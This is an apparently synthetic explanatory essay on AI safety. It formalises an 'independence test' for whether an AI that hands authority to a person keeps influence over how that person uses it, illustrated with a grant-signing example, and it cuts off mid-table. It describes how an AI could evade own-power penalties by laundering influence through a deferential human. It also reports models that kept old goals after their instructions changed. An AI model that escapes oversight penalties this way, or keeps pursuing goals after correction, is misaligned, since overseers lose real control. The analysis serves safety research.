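# When an AI gives power to people: testing whether their choices are independent of what the AI later wants

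## When an AI system hands power to a person

AI systems now often work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps, with access to accounts, software tools and sometimes money. Researchers in AI safety worry that such a system may gather more power than its designers intended, since power helps with almost any goal. One response is to add a penalty for gaining power to the system's objective. An obvious way for the system to reduce this penalty is to give power away, by granting a person authority, money, access or some other means of affecting outcomes. The *handover* is the moment when the system gives a person power, and the *later use* is what the person then does with it.

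Suppose a charitable foundation runs an AI system that holds signing authority over a grant budget. A coastal town has asked for flood barriers and a library, but the budget covers only one of them. The foundation's board must confirm every grant, and it confirms nine out of ten. In March the AI system transfers its signing authority to Mara, a programme officer. In April she signs for the flood barriers, which the AI system also favoured, so it is not yet clear whose decision it was.

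### Power to sign, power over the signer

Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales's philosophical study of how AI systems might take power from people, similarly treats power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money is the usual example. Signing authority is another, because it is as useful to someone who wants a library as to someone who wants barriers.

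Power in this sense can't always be measured on a single scale. Tarsney (2025) proved in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. For example, controlling a large grant lets an agent do things that a seat on the committee that writes next year's rules does not, and vice versa. Any single number for how much power the AI has therefore depends on which goals we choose to measure it with.

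Bales separates *power-to*, the capacity to do many different things, from *power-over*, the ability to get another person to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to can grow without anyone losing it. For example, when a researcher cures a cancer, the researcher gains wealth and the patients gain years of working life. Power-over is always held over someone. It can be harmless, as when a basketball coach runs training with the team's consent, and it can exist without anyone exercising it.

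The handover in March gave Mara a power-to, the power to sign, but it didn't settle who has power-over. If the AI system can get her to sign what it wants, it has power over her, and through her it keeps most of its old power to fund what it likes. Bales makes the general point that controlling people's work is itself a way of getting things done. This arrangement can fairly be called *laundering of influence*, because the system keeps its influence over outcomes while someone else appears to hold the power.

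### Putting a price on the AI's own power

An *own-power penalty* is a term in an AI system's objective that penalizes the system for increasing its own ability to achieve a range of goals. The best-known such method is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency* for a different purpose. They imagined a factory robot with a badly written reward and wanted to keep it from breaking expensive equipment before its designers could correct the mistake. They made the robot preserve its ability to pursue goals other than its own, reasoning that this would probably also preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal.

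The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which can be random. For each of them the system estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the best total score it could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then did its utmost for that goal (later rewards count for somewhat less than early ones). It compares that figure with the one for doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

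$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$\text{Adjusted reward} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

The formula adds up how much the action changes the system's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, then divides that total by the ability the system would have if it did nothing. It multiplies the result by a strictness setting $\lambda$ and subtracts this from the ordinary reward $R$.

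Two auxiliary goals are enough to show how the penalty works in the grant example. One goal scores 1 if the town gets barriers, and the other scores 1 if it gets a library. If we ignore the discount for later rewards, each $Q$ is the AI system's best chance of bringing that project about. While the system holds signing authority and does nothing, both chances are 0.9 because the board sometimes refuses, so the scale is their sum, 1.8. If the system talked the board out of its right to refuse, both chances would rise to 1.0 and the penalty would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With $\lambda$ = 1, this would reduce the system's reward by 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.

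Suppose the calculation for the handover treats Mara's choice as a coin toss that the AI system cannot affect. She signs for barriers half the time and the board confirms nine times in ten, so each chance falls to 0.45 and the system's measured power drops by half.

However, the formula takes absolute values, so it penalizes a loss of ability as much as an equal gain, and this handover would receive a penalty of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a system about to be switched off can raise its abilities by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone does not count that. In their tests, the versions that counted only losses did disable the switch. An own-power penalty as defined above counts only gains, so it also penalizes disabling the switch, but it does not penalize giving authority away.

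In its first trials, in five very small simulated worlds, the method worked well with as few as five random auxiliary goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single random goal was enough in much larger worlds. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a method derived from it as one of five parts of a design for corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to accept correction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three familiar practical complaints: the system has to work out optimal values for every auxiliary goal, the designer has no principled way to set $\lambda$, and there is no guaranteed limit on how often the system still does harm.

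A different criticism matters more for handovers. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build their own measure of human power and point out that attainable utility preservation measures what an action forecloses for the agent, not what people are able to do. The AI system's score can therefore fall whether Mara has gained a great deal or nothing.

### Two Maras, one signature

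There are two possible versions of Mara. The studious Mara spent the winter reading the flood maps and would sign for barriers whatever the AI system favoured. The obliging Mara has found that her work at the foundation goes more smoothly when grants match the system's objective. She ignores the system's messages, but she checks a register where the technical staff publish its current objective, and signs accordingly. The AI system cannot edit the register. This April, the published objective favours barriers.

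Both Maras sign for barriers, on the same form and for the same amount. An auditor who had every document but didn't know what either woman was thinking could not tell them apart. If the AI system had come to favour the library, though, the studious Mara would still have signed for barriers, while the obliging Mara would have signed for the library. So only the studious Mara has gained a power to fund things, because the obliging Mara funds whatever the AI system favours.

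A more careful calculation of the AI system's power sometimes exposes the channel. The table gives the AI system's best chance of each project under different assumptions about Mara, with $\lambda$ = 1.

| What the AI system does | Barriers | Library | Cost, gains and losses | Cost, gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its authority and does nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Talks the board out of its right to refuse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
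| Hands over to Mara, treated as a coin toss | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hands over to the studious Mara | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hands over to a Mara who obeys its messages | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands over to the obliging Mara, who reads the register | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

If Mara obeyed messages, the AI system could still get either project by asking, and an accurate calculation shows that it has lost no power at all. The obliging Mara is the awkward case. No message moves her, so the system's chance of a library is zero for as long as the register favours barriers, and her row matches the studious Mara's exactly. The reason is that attainable utility varies what the AI system *does* and holds fixed what it actually *wants*. The obliging Mara responds to what it wants. In the last column every handover costs nothing, so a penalty on gains gives the system no reason to prefer one Mara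 to another. (Stuart Armstrong had already shown in 2020, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, that a helper outside an AI system's control can escape such penalties.)

### What it means for an AI system to want something

Saying that an AI system wants something needs some defence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, responds to the objection that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. He accepts this for calculators, but argues that for AI agents it is increasingly useful to adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a system as having beliefs and goals because the description predicts its behaviour. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also concedes that the field still lacks a precise definition of a goal.

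A minimal definition of preference is enough for Mara's case. An AI system has preferences if it consistently tends to choose some things over others, whether or not it feels anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for such tendencies in 20 language models. They offered each model two tasks and made it carry out the one it picked. The models chose the shorter version of a job more readily when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

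A disposition that an AI system shows in one kind of choice may not affect its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first established that seven models had coherent rankings of outcomes. They then told each model that good work on a writing task would bring about an outcome it ranked high, or one it ranked low. Blind judges favoured the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better work. Asking the foundation's AI system whether it prefers barriers or libraries is therefore a poor guide to what it will pursue. For this reason, "the AI's later preferences" will mean the aims that guide its conduct after the handover.

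Those aims can change through learning, retraining or new instructions. They may also change with the character a model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the preferences a model displays belong to the persona it has adopted.

Changing an AI system's instructions does not always change its aims. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. They then changed the goal in the standing instructions to minimising emissions and had the same model continue for 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts mostly switched. Anyone who tests Mara by altering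 the AI system therefore needs to check first that the system's aims have changed.

### Changing one thing

Rewriting the instructions in the middle of a run is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable from outside, without changing its causes, and seeing what else changes. If $A$ stands for the AI's later preferences, then do($A$ = library) means that somebody makes the system favour the library, by any technical means. This differs from waiting for the system's preferences to change on their own. A report of a coming storm might lead both the AI and Mara to favour barriers, even if neither influenced the other. An intervention on $A$ changes the AI's preferences without involving the storm report.

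Interventions concern chances, such as the share of officers like Mara who would sign for the library under do($A$ = library) or under do($A$ = barriers). A *counterfactual* concerns a single case that has already happened, and describes what this same Mara would have done in the same circumstances if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe this directly, since Mara signs only once, but counterfactuals are still useful in the theory of agency. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a system as trying to influence something only if the system would have acted differently had its actions had different consequences, and treats any other effect as incidental.

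We can ask the same kind of question about Mara. Under the *independence test*, the power is hers only if she would later use it the same way whatever the AI system came to want after the handover. The obliging Mara fails this test. The studious Mara passes even though she signs for exactly what the AI system favours, because agreement with the system does not count against anyone.

The test is a proposal, and no single work states it in this form. It draws on Bales for the distinction between holding a power and holding power over its holder, and on Turner and colleagues for the kind of penalty that can make a handover attractive. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) is the closest formal work, and studies an AI system that can only give advice. Oberman computes a person's power as what they could still secure if their own choices took no account of the advice,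 and the adviser's power as how far it can push events from the course the person would otherwise have taken. Oberman assumes that the person's own choices are independent. The test checks whether Mara's choices are independent of the AI system's preferences, which can affect her by routes other than advice.

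## The independence test stated exactly

The studious Mara would sign for flood barriers whatever the AI system came to want, while the obliging Mara would sign for whatever the register lists as its objective. The argument that only the studious Mara has gained a power of her own has three premises:

1. An agent has power over an outcome to the extent that its preferences make a difference to that outcome.
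2. If Mara's later use varies with the AI's later preferences, those preferences make a difference through her.
3. To that extent, the power she appears to hold is the AI's.

It follows that the power is wholly Mara's only if her later use does not vary with the AI's later preferences.

### What the premises assume

Premise 1 comes from political science. *The descriptive analysis of power* (Nagel, 1975) treats power as an actual or potential causal relation between what an actor prefers and what happens. The more familiar idea of power-over, getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do, goes back to Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). The two definitions can give different results for the obliging Mara. The AI system does nothing to her, since she reads its objective in a register that it cannot edit, so it is hard to say that it *gets* her to sign. But its preference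 is a cause of her signature, which is enough to count as power under Nagel's definition.

A critic could reject premise 1 and define power by options instead. On the definition Tarsney uses, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. As long as the register favours barriers, nothing the AI system does will make the obliging Mara sign for a library, so it has no power over her choice in this sense. I think this definition misses the designers' worry that events will come to follow the AI's aims. If retraining made the system favour libraries, the obliging Mara would sign for one without the system doing anything.

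In a similar debate among political scientists, Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler held that power is a general ability, like the solubility of salt, and that we should measure it from the rules of a decision procedure without mentioning the agent's preferences. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that an agent's real options depend on how other people will respond, which depends on what those people want and expect. Mara's case supports the reply, because the foundation's rules are identical for both Maras and a measure based only on those rules would assign them the same power.

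Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, turn the reply into a procedure. They hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary one agent's, and list the resulting outcomes, which they call the agent's *menu*. For Mara's signature, the AI system's menu is {barriers} with the studious Mara and {barriers, library} with the obliging one. However, Basteck and Lojkine only consider procedures in which everyone does best by reporting their preferences truthfully, so that wanting a thing and asking for it have the same effect. With the register, the effects differ, because the obliging Mara responds to what the system wants and ignores what it asks for. Applying the menu to her therefore relies on premise 1, and someone who prefers the definition by options could still object.

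Premise 2 assumes that the variation is causal, unlike the agreement that a shared storm report might produce. It also assumes that Mara's signature has consequences. The board confirms nine grants in ten, so with the obliging Mara the chance of a library is 0.9 if the system favours one and 0 if it doesn't. If the board had privately decided to refuse every library, her signature would still follow the system's preference, but that preference would not affect whether the town got a library.

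Premise 3 is the weakest of the three because several parties can have power over the same outcome. When a committee votes two to one, each member of the majority could have reversed the result. Similarly, an officer might sign for a library only if the AI system favours it *and* she judges the flood risk to be low, so her choice depends on both the system and her own judgement. We can therefore measure how far her choice depends on the system to find out how much power it has kept, but we can't subtract that figure from 1 to find out how much she has gained. Even complete independence wouldn't prove that she is in charge, since a coin toss is also independent of the AI.

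### Seeing, doing and imagining

"Does not vary with" can mean three different things, which correspond to the three levels of causal question identified by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls these seeing, doing and imagining. A doctor who asks what a symptom reveals about a disease is asking about association. Someone who asks whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is asking about an intervention, and someone who wonders what would have happened had they acted differently is asking a counterfactual question.

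Let $A$ be the AI's later preference and $H$ the person's use of the power. Let $U$ be all other influences on $H$ that $A$ does not affect, such as the flood maps, the budget and the person's temperament. A causal model gives $H$ as a function of $A$ and $U$, and $H_a(u)$ is the choice the person would make in circumstances $u$ if someone set the AI's preference to $a$. Independence is defined differently at each level.

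*Observed independence* holds if the choices in the records are equally common whatever the AI happened to favour:

$$P(H=h \mid A=a) = P(H=h) \quad \text{for every choice } h \text{ and every } a \text{ that occurs}$$

*Independence under intervention* holds if setting the AI's preference from outside leaves the chances of every choice unchanged:

$$P(H=h \mid do(A=a)) = P(H=h \mid do(A=a')) \quad \text{for all } h, a, a'$$

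*Counterfactual independence* holds if the same person in the same circumstances would have made the same choice under every preference:

$$H_a(u) = H_{a'}(u) \quad \text{for all } a, a' \text{ and every } u \text{ that can arise}$$

An auditor can check the observed version from old files, but it can mislead in both directions, one of which the storm report illustrates. It can also give no answer. If the AI system has favoured barriers all year, the files contain no case of $A$ = library, so $P(H \mid A = \text{library})$ is undefined. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) points out that probabilities under intervention avoid this problem because they come from the mechanism, not the record. We can work out what the obliging Mara would do under do($A$ = library) even if no AI system has ever wanted a library.

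The independence test is the counterfactual version. If no individual choice would change, no average can change, so the test implies independence under intervention, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Followers and contrarians

Suppose the foundation employs many officers. Half are followers, who sign for whatever the AI system favours, and half are contrarians, who sign for the opposite. If the technical staff make the system favour the library, the followers sign for the library and the contrarians sign for barriers. If the staff make it favour barriers, the two groups swap. Either way, exactly half the officers sign for the library.

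So independence under intervention holds exactly for an officer drawn at random, even though counterfactual independence fails for every officer. An experimenter who assigned the AI's preference at random and compared averages would find no effect, even with a million officers.

This gap is a general feature of causal reasoning. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, under which two models that agree on every question at one level can generally still disagree at a higher one. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the levels using *potential outcomes*, meaning the choices a person would make under each setting. An experiment gives the distribution of each potential outcome separately. To know whether an officer's choice would change, we need both outcomes together, but no officer can sign the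 same grant under both settings.

Averages still put limits on the answer. Let $p$ be the share of officers who sign for the library under do($A$ = library), and $q$ the share who do so under do($A$ = barriers). Then the share of officers whose choice would change must satisfy:

$$|p-q| \;\le\; P(H_{\text{library}} \neq H_{\text{barriers}}) \;\le\; \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

The lower limit applies when as many officers as possible sign for the same project under both settings, and the upper limit when as few as possible do. For the followers and contrarians, $p = q = 0.5$, so the limits are 0 and 1, and the averages are consistent with any share of officers depending on the AI. But if only 5% of officers sign for the library under each setting, at most 10% can be dependent, which happens if no officer signs for it under both.

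If $p$ and $q$ are each exactly 0 or 1, the limits coincide and the experiment gives a definite answer. This is consistent with a result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) that the gap between the two levels closes for any fully deterministic model. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that in other cases, a definite answer about an individual requires stronger assumptions about the mechanism. Without them, we may have only limits like these.

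### Dependence is not yet control

The contrarians are also a problem for premise 3. Their choices depend entirely on the AI's preferences, but it would be strange to call their power the AI's, since the AI gets the opposite of what it wants.

Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, ask whether a participant in a group decision could alter the outcome if they wanted to, and whether the change would match the change in their preference in size and direction. A contrarian could alter the outcome, but the change would not match their preference in direction. Some definitions of power require this match in direction. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) quotes one from the economist Samuel Bowles, under which A has power over B if A can use sanctions, or the threat of them, to affect B's actions in ways that further A's interests.

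*Control* is dependence that runs in the AI's favour, so that what it wants becomes more likely because it wants it. With two projects, we can measure it as a difference:

$$C = P(H=\text{library} \mid do(A=\text{library})) - P(H=\text{library} \mid do(A=\text{barriers}))$$

This is +1 for a follower and −1 for a contrarian. Premise 3 is more defensible if we restrict it to positive values of $C$, so that the power is the AI's to the extent that the person's choices depend on the AI's preferences in a way that *favours* the AI.

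The restriction shouldn't replace the independence test, though. A contrarian doesn't serve the AI, but she isn't making up her own mind either, and anyone who can set the AI's aims can steer her by setting them to the opposite of what they want. Her contrariness may also protect less than it seems to, because it depends on the register being accurate and the AI system being unable to edit it. If she relied on what the system told her it wanted, a system that wanted barriers could get them by asking for a library.

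Control also differs from getting what you want. As *power and luck* (2012) describes, the political theorist Brian Barry used "luck" for the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying increases that probability. When the AI system happens to want barriers, it gets them from the studious Mara without trying, which is luck in Barry's sense.

### Measuring how much

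Real officers are seldom pure followers or perfectly independent, so a yes-or-no test will fail nearly everyone. The simplest graded measure is the *dependence score*, the largest change in the probabilities of a person's choices that we can produce by setting the AI's preference differently:

$$\delta = \max_{a,a'} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_h \big| P(h \mid do(a)) - P(h \mid do(a')) \big|$$

The quantity being maximised is the *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

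Suppose an officer who leans towards the AI's view signs for the library with probability 0.8 if the AI favours the library and 0.3 if it favours barriers. Her probabilities of signing for barriers are then 0.2 and 0.7. Each project's probability differs by 0.5 between the two cases, and $\delta$ is half the sum of these differences, so $\delta$ = 0.5. With two projects and two preferences, $\delta$ equals $|p-q|$, the lower limit on the share of officers whose choice would change. In this example, at least half of such signatures would therefore be different if the AI favoured the other project.

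Ay and Polani offer another measure, *information flow*. They compare it to putting a dye in a river to see where the water goes. Ordinary measures of shared information can't do this job, because two variables that copy the same coin toss share one full bit of information although neither affects the other. Information flow replaces observed probabilities with probabilities under intervention:

$$I(A \to H) = \sum_a P(a) \sum_h P(h \mid do(a)) \, \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} P(a') \, P(h \mid do(a'))}$$

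The fraction compares how likely a choice is under one AI preference with how likely it is on average over all of them. Suppose the AI system is equally likely to favour either project. The average chance that the leaning officer signs for the library is then 0.55. The two preferences contribute:

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.55} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.45} \approx 0.198$$

$$0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.55} + 0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.45} \approx 0.184$$

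The flow is the mean of these, about 0.19 bits. If the person always chose the project the AI prefers, the flow would be 1 bit, the maximum when the AI is equally likely to prefer either of two projects.

| Who signs | Chance of library if AI favours library | Chance of library if AI favours barriers | Dependence score | Information flow (bits) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The studious Mara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
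| The obliging Mara, a follower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| A contrarian | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| An officer drawn at random, half followers and half contrarians | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leaning officer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.19 | +0.5 |

The two measures diverge when some AI preferences are rare. If the system favours the library only one time in a hundred, the flow from the leaning officer drops to about 0.008 bits, while the dependence score stays at 0.5. If it never favours the library, the flow is zero even for the obliging Mara. Ay and Polani state that zero flow guarantees causal independence only if every value has some chance of occurring. This is a serious drawback in a test about what an AI system *might* come to want, so the dependence score seems the better choice. Information flow is more useful for describing how much of the AI's influence actually passes through a person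 under the preferences it usually has.

Oberman also requires a measure of power that doesn't rest on a guess about which goals are likely, and uses total variation distance. But Oberman compares events with and without the advice, whereas the dependence score compares one AI preference with another. A system's alarming messages might make Mara sign for barriers whatever its preferences are, when she would have chosen the library if left alone. Oberman's comparison would then show a large effect, but the dependence score would be 0 because her choice doesn't vary with the system's preferences. Someone who wants to know whether Mara has been left alone needs Oberman's comparison as well.

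### What a full statement has to fix

To check whether Mara is independent of the AI, we first need to specify which of the AI's preferences we are considering, which of her uses of power count, over what period, and what we hold constant.

The range of AI preferences matters because the score is a maximum, so adding a preference can raise it but never lower it. If we allow every conceivable preference, almost nobody passes. For example, if the AI system came to want to empty the foundation's accounts, the studious Mara would hear of it and sensibly freeze all grants, which would change her later use. We could narrow the range to preferences that the other participants hold, a rule that Basteck and Lojkine attribute to Görlach and Motz. In the grant example, that would mean the projects that the board, the town or Mara might want. Basteck and Lojkine object that this rule leaves nothing to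 vary if there is only one participant, but a handover always involves at least two.

Testing only small changes in preference can also miss influence. In an example from Napel and Widgrén, three voters choose a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and the middle preference wins. Suppose two voters want 0.4 and 0.6, and the third wants 0.2. If the third voter moves to 0.3, the result stays at 0.4, so that voter looks powerless. If the third voter moves to 0.5, the result becomes 0.5. An officer might likewise ignore a slight shift in the AI's aims but follow a large one.

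An evaluator can describe the uses that count coarsely or finely. Suppose Mara always signs for barriers but gives the contract to whichever builder the AI system favours. If $H$ includes only the project, her score is 0. If it includes both the project and the builder, her score is 1. A finer description never lowers the score, so an evaluator who wants a low one has an incentive to keep the description coarse. But nobody should fail the test because the AI's aims affect what time of day they sign. Someone has to decide which features of a grant matter, because probability theory doesn't determine this.

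The period matters because a series of choices can depend on what the AI wants even if no single choice does. Suppose the foundation funds one of two towns in April and one of them again in October, and the AI system cares only whether the money goes to one town or both. Mara chooses the April town by tossing a coin. In October she picks the same town if the system favours concentrating the money, and the other town if it favours spreading it. Each grant, taken alone, is equally likely to go to either town whatever the AI wants, so the score for each month is 0, but the score for the two grants together is 1. $H$ must therefore be the whole series of choices in the period, and the statement of the test should specify whether the AI's preference is set once or can change during the period.

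Deciding what to hold constant is the hardest part of specifying the test. The natural rule is to fix whatever the AI's preferences do not affect, such as the weather forecast and the size of the budget, and let everything else respond. Fixing more than that changes the question. In an example based on one of Ay and Polani's networks, the foundation's director has always wanted the same project as the AI system, and Mara has always signed for it. She might follow the system whatever the director wants, or she might follow them when they agree and toss a coin when they don't. The files look the same in both cases. If we fix the director's preference and vary the AI's, the dependence score is 1 and the information flow is 1 bit in the first case, compared with 0.5 and about 0.31 bits in the second.

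Holding one route fixed can also reveal dependence that cancels out overall. Suppose Mara reads the AI's objective in both the register and a staff newsletter. She signs for barriers if they agree, and for the library if they differ, because she suspects a mistake. A change in the AI's aims changes both documents, so she always signs for barriers and passes the test. If someone froze the newsletter, a change in the register would make her sign for the library. Passing seems right, since what the AI wants makes no difference to what she does, but she would fail if the newsletter were late to report a change.

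The intervention must also affect Mara only by changing the AI's aims. If the technical staff tell the office they have changed the system, she may react to the announcement. And if the AI's aims affect her through the quality of its advice, we have to decide whether responding to good information should count against her.

With these choices made, a full statement for Mara might be: whether the AI prefers barriers or the library, she would name the same project and builder on every grant she signs between April and December, with the forecasts, budget and board rules held as they actually are. A graded version would set a maximum score instead of requiring that no choice change.

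### When someone else sets the AI's aims

Somebody may be able to set the AI's preferences. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. If the foundation's system worked like this, a designated person could make it favour the library on Monday and barriers on Tuesday. The obliging Mara would choose whichever it favoured, so her choices would depend on that person through the AI.

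Let $D$ be the developer's instruction. If $D$ affects Mara only through the AI's aims, her dependence on the developer can't exceed her dependence on the AI, and it is smaller if the AI's aims don't always follow instructions. Menon and colleagues found that simulated fund managers sometimes kept pursuing profit after new instructions told them to cut emissions. If resetting the AI to favour the library works six times in ten and otherwise leaves it favouring barriers, the obliging Mara has a score of 1 with respect to the AI and 0.6 with respect to a developer who chooses between the two instructions.

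Evaluators can separate the two kinds of dependence with two interventions. They can change the AI's aims but not the developer's instructions, which imitates an unplanned drift in the AI's aims. Or they can change the instructions and measure how much Mara's choices change. If the developer is the foundation's own board, a strong effect on her choices may just reflect an ordinary chain of command. If the developer is an outside company, a strong effect means the company can decide which projects the foundation funds, even though Mara's name is on the form and the own-power penalty applies only to the AI.

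## Whether the power follows the person's own values

Two other programme officers at the foundation would also pass the independence test, as the studious Mara does. Tom finds grant decisions agonising, so he tosses a coin. Ines signs for whichever application reached the office first, as her predecessor did. What the AI system later wants can't affect how Tom's coin lands or which application arrived first, so both officers have a dependence score of 0. But neither has gained much power over what the town gets. For example, if Tom came to think that barriers were a waste of money, he would still sign for them half the time.

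What Mara signs depends on what she cares about, which isn't true of Tom or Ines. She signed for barriers because she wants fewer people to drown. If she had cared more about children with nowhere to read, she would have signed for the library after seeing the same flood maps. This suggests a second requirement besides independence, that the person would later use the power differently if their own values were different.

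We can measure this in the same way as control, by setting the person's values $V$ from outside while holding the AI's preference at $a$:

$$R(a) = P(H=\text{library} \mid do(V=\text{library}, A=a)) - P(H=\text{library} \mid do(V=\text{barriers}, A=a))$$

This *responsiveness* is 1 for the studious Mara and 0 for Tom and Ines. It would be −1 for an officer whose form had its two boxes swapped, because her values would determine the grant but she would get the opposite of what she wanted.

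Rules complicate this a little. Ines inherited her rule, but suppose she had adopted it herself last winter because she thinks it unfair to make early applicants wait. Different values then would have led her to a different rule, which might have changed what she signed in April. So the answer can depend on how far back we vary her values. If the board imposed the rule on her, the power may belong to the board.

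### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, proposed a condition in 2020 that varies a person's goals in this way. An AI system is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if turning it on leaves the person at least as able to achieve every one of them:

$$\text{AU}_g(\text{on}) \ge \text{AU}_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } g \text{ in the set}$$

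$\text{AU}_g$, the person's attainable utility, is how well they would do on goal $g$ if it were their goal and they pursued it with their actual abilities. Non-obstruction uses the person's abilities, whereas the penalty in attainable utility preservation used the AI system's own.

Turner illustrated the condition with a small game. A person decides whether to turn an AI on. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends.

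There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. An AI that always picks pancakes makes the person worse off under the four rankings that don't put pancakes first. An AI that always picks donuts makes them worse off under the three rankings that put dogs above donuts, and an AI that always picks dogs does so under the other three. Whatever the AI picks, it makes the person worse off under at least half of the rankings. The person can't get pancakes without the AI, but their own ranking decides what happens while it is off and makes no difference once it is on.

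The AI can't tailor its choice to a goal it doesn't know. But the person's actions depend on that goal, so an AI can avoid obstructing many different goals by leaving the person able to direct what happens. Turner's account of manipulation has the same basis. He describes manipulation as steering someone towards an action in a way that works whatever their preferences are. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones no matter what they had liked beforehand, the AI is probably manipulating them.

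Testing whether the power follows a person's own values detects a kind of influence that the independence test misses. For example, alarming messages might persuade every officer to choose flood barriers, whatever the AI system favoured. The officers' responsiveness to their own values would then be 0, because officers with quite different values would all sign for barriers.

Non-obstruction handles the obliging Mara poorly because the result depends on what she would do with the AI turned off. If the register went blank and she started to think for herself, turning the AI on obstructs her whenever her own goal differs from the one in the register. If she would go on following the last entry, turning the AI on makes no difference and the system passes. Turner acknowledges a more dramatic version of this problem, in which an AI counts as non-obstructive if another AI was about to take over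 and do equal harm anyway.

The condition can also forbid an AI from sharing useful information. A commenter on the proposal imagined someone who hasn't worked out which of two goals is theirs, and whose current plan is ideal for the first but only 40% as good for the second. An AI could point out a plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and far better for the second. Telling them about it would slightly reduce what they achieve if the first goal is theirs, so a strict reading of the condition forbids it. Turner allows a small tolerance, but someone has to choose its size.

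He offered non-obstruction as a way to think about AI systems, not as a rule for building them, since nobody can work out a person's best plan for every goal. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed non-obstruction formally. They also defined a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability, and proved it implies that the system shuts down when appropriate and that the user keeps their autonomy and avoids harm.

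### Queen Alice orders dinner

Max Harms, who co-wrote *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, tried in 2024 to express a similar idea as a number. In his account, a person has power over part of the world if their values shape it *through their actions*. His first attempt compared the person's action with doing nothing. He dropped it because of a case in which an AI reads someone's body language and gives them whatever they want, so the person is satisfied even though their choice of action is irrelevant.

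His revised formula separates the two routes by which values can affect the world. Let $D(v, w)$ be the outcome when the person *acts* on values $v$, while anyone who reads their values directly, from their face or their diary, finds values $w$. Then:

$$\text{local power}(v) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\, v(D(v,w)) - v(D(w,w)) \,\big]$$

In the first term, the person acts on their own values, while everyone who looks past their actions is misled. In the second term, the action comes from the random values $w$ too. We judge both outcomes by $v$, the person's own values. If the first term is higher, the world is responding to what the person does.

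Harms's example is a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Unreliable servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. The random values $w$ are equally likely to make any dish the favourite, so the second term is the average of Alice's values for the three dishes, about 13.3.

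| | Unreliable servants | Reliable servants | Servants who read her wishes and ignore her orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of pizza in the first term | 64.5% | 90% | 33.3% |
| Chance of cake | 17.75% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Chance of broccoli | 17.75% | 5% | 33.3% |
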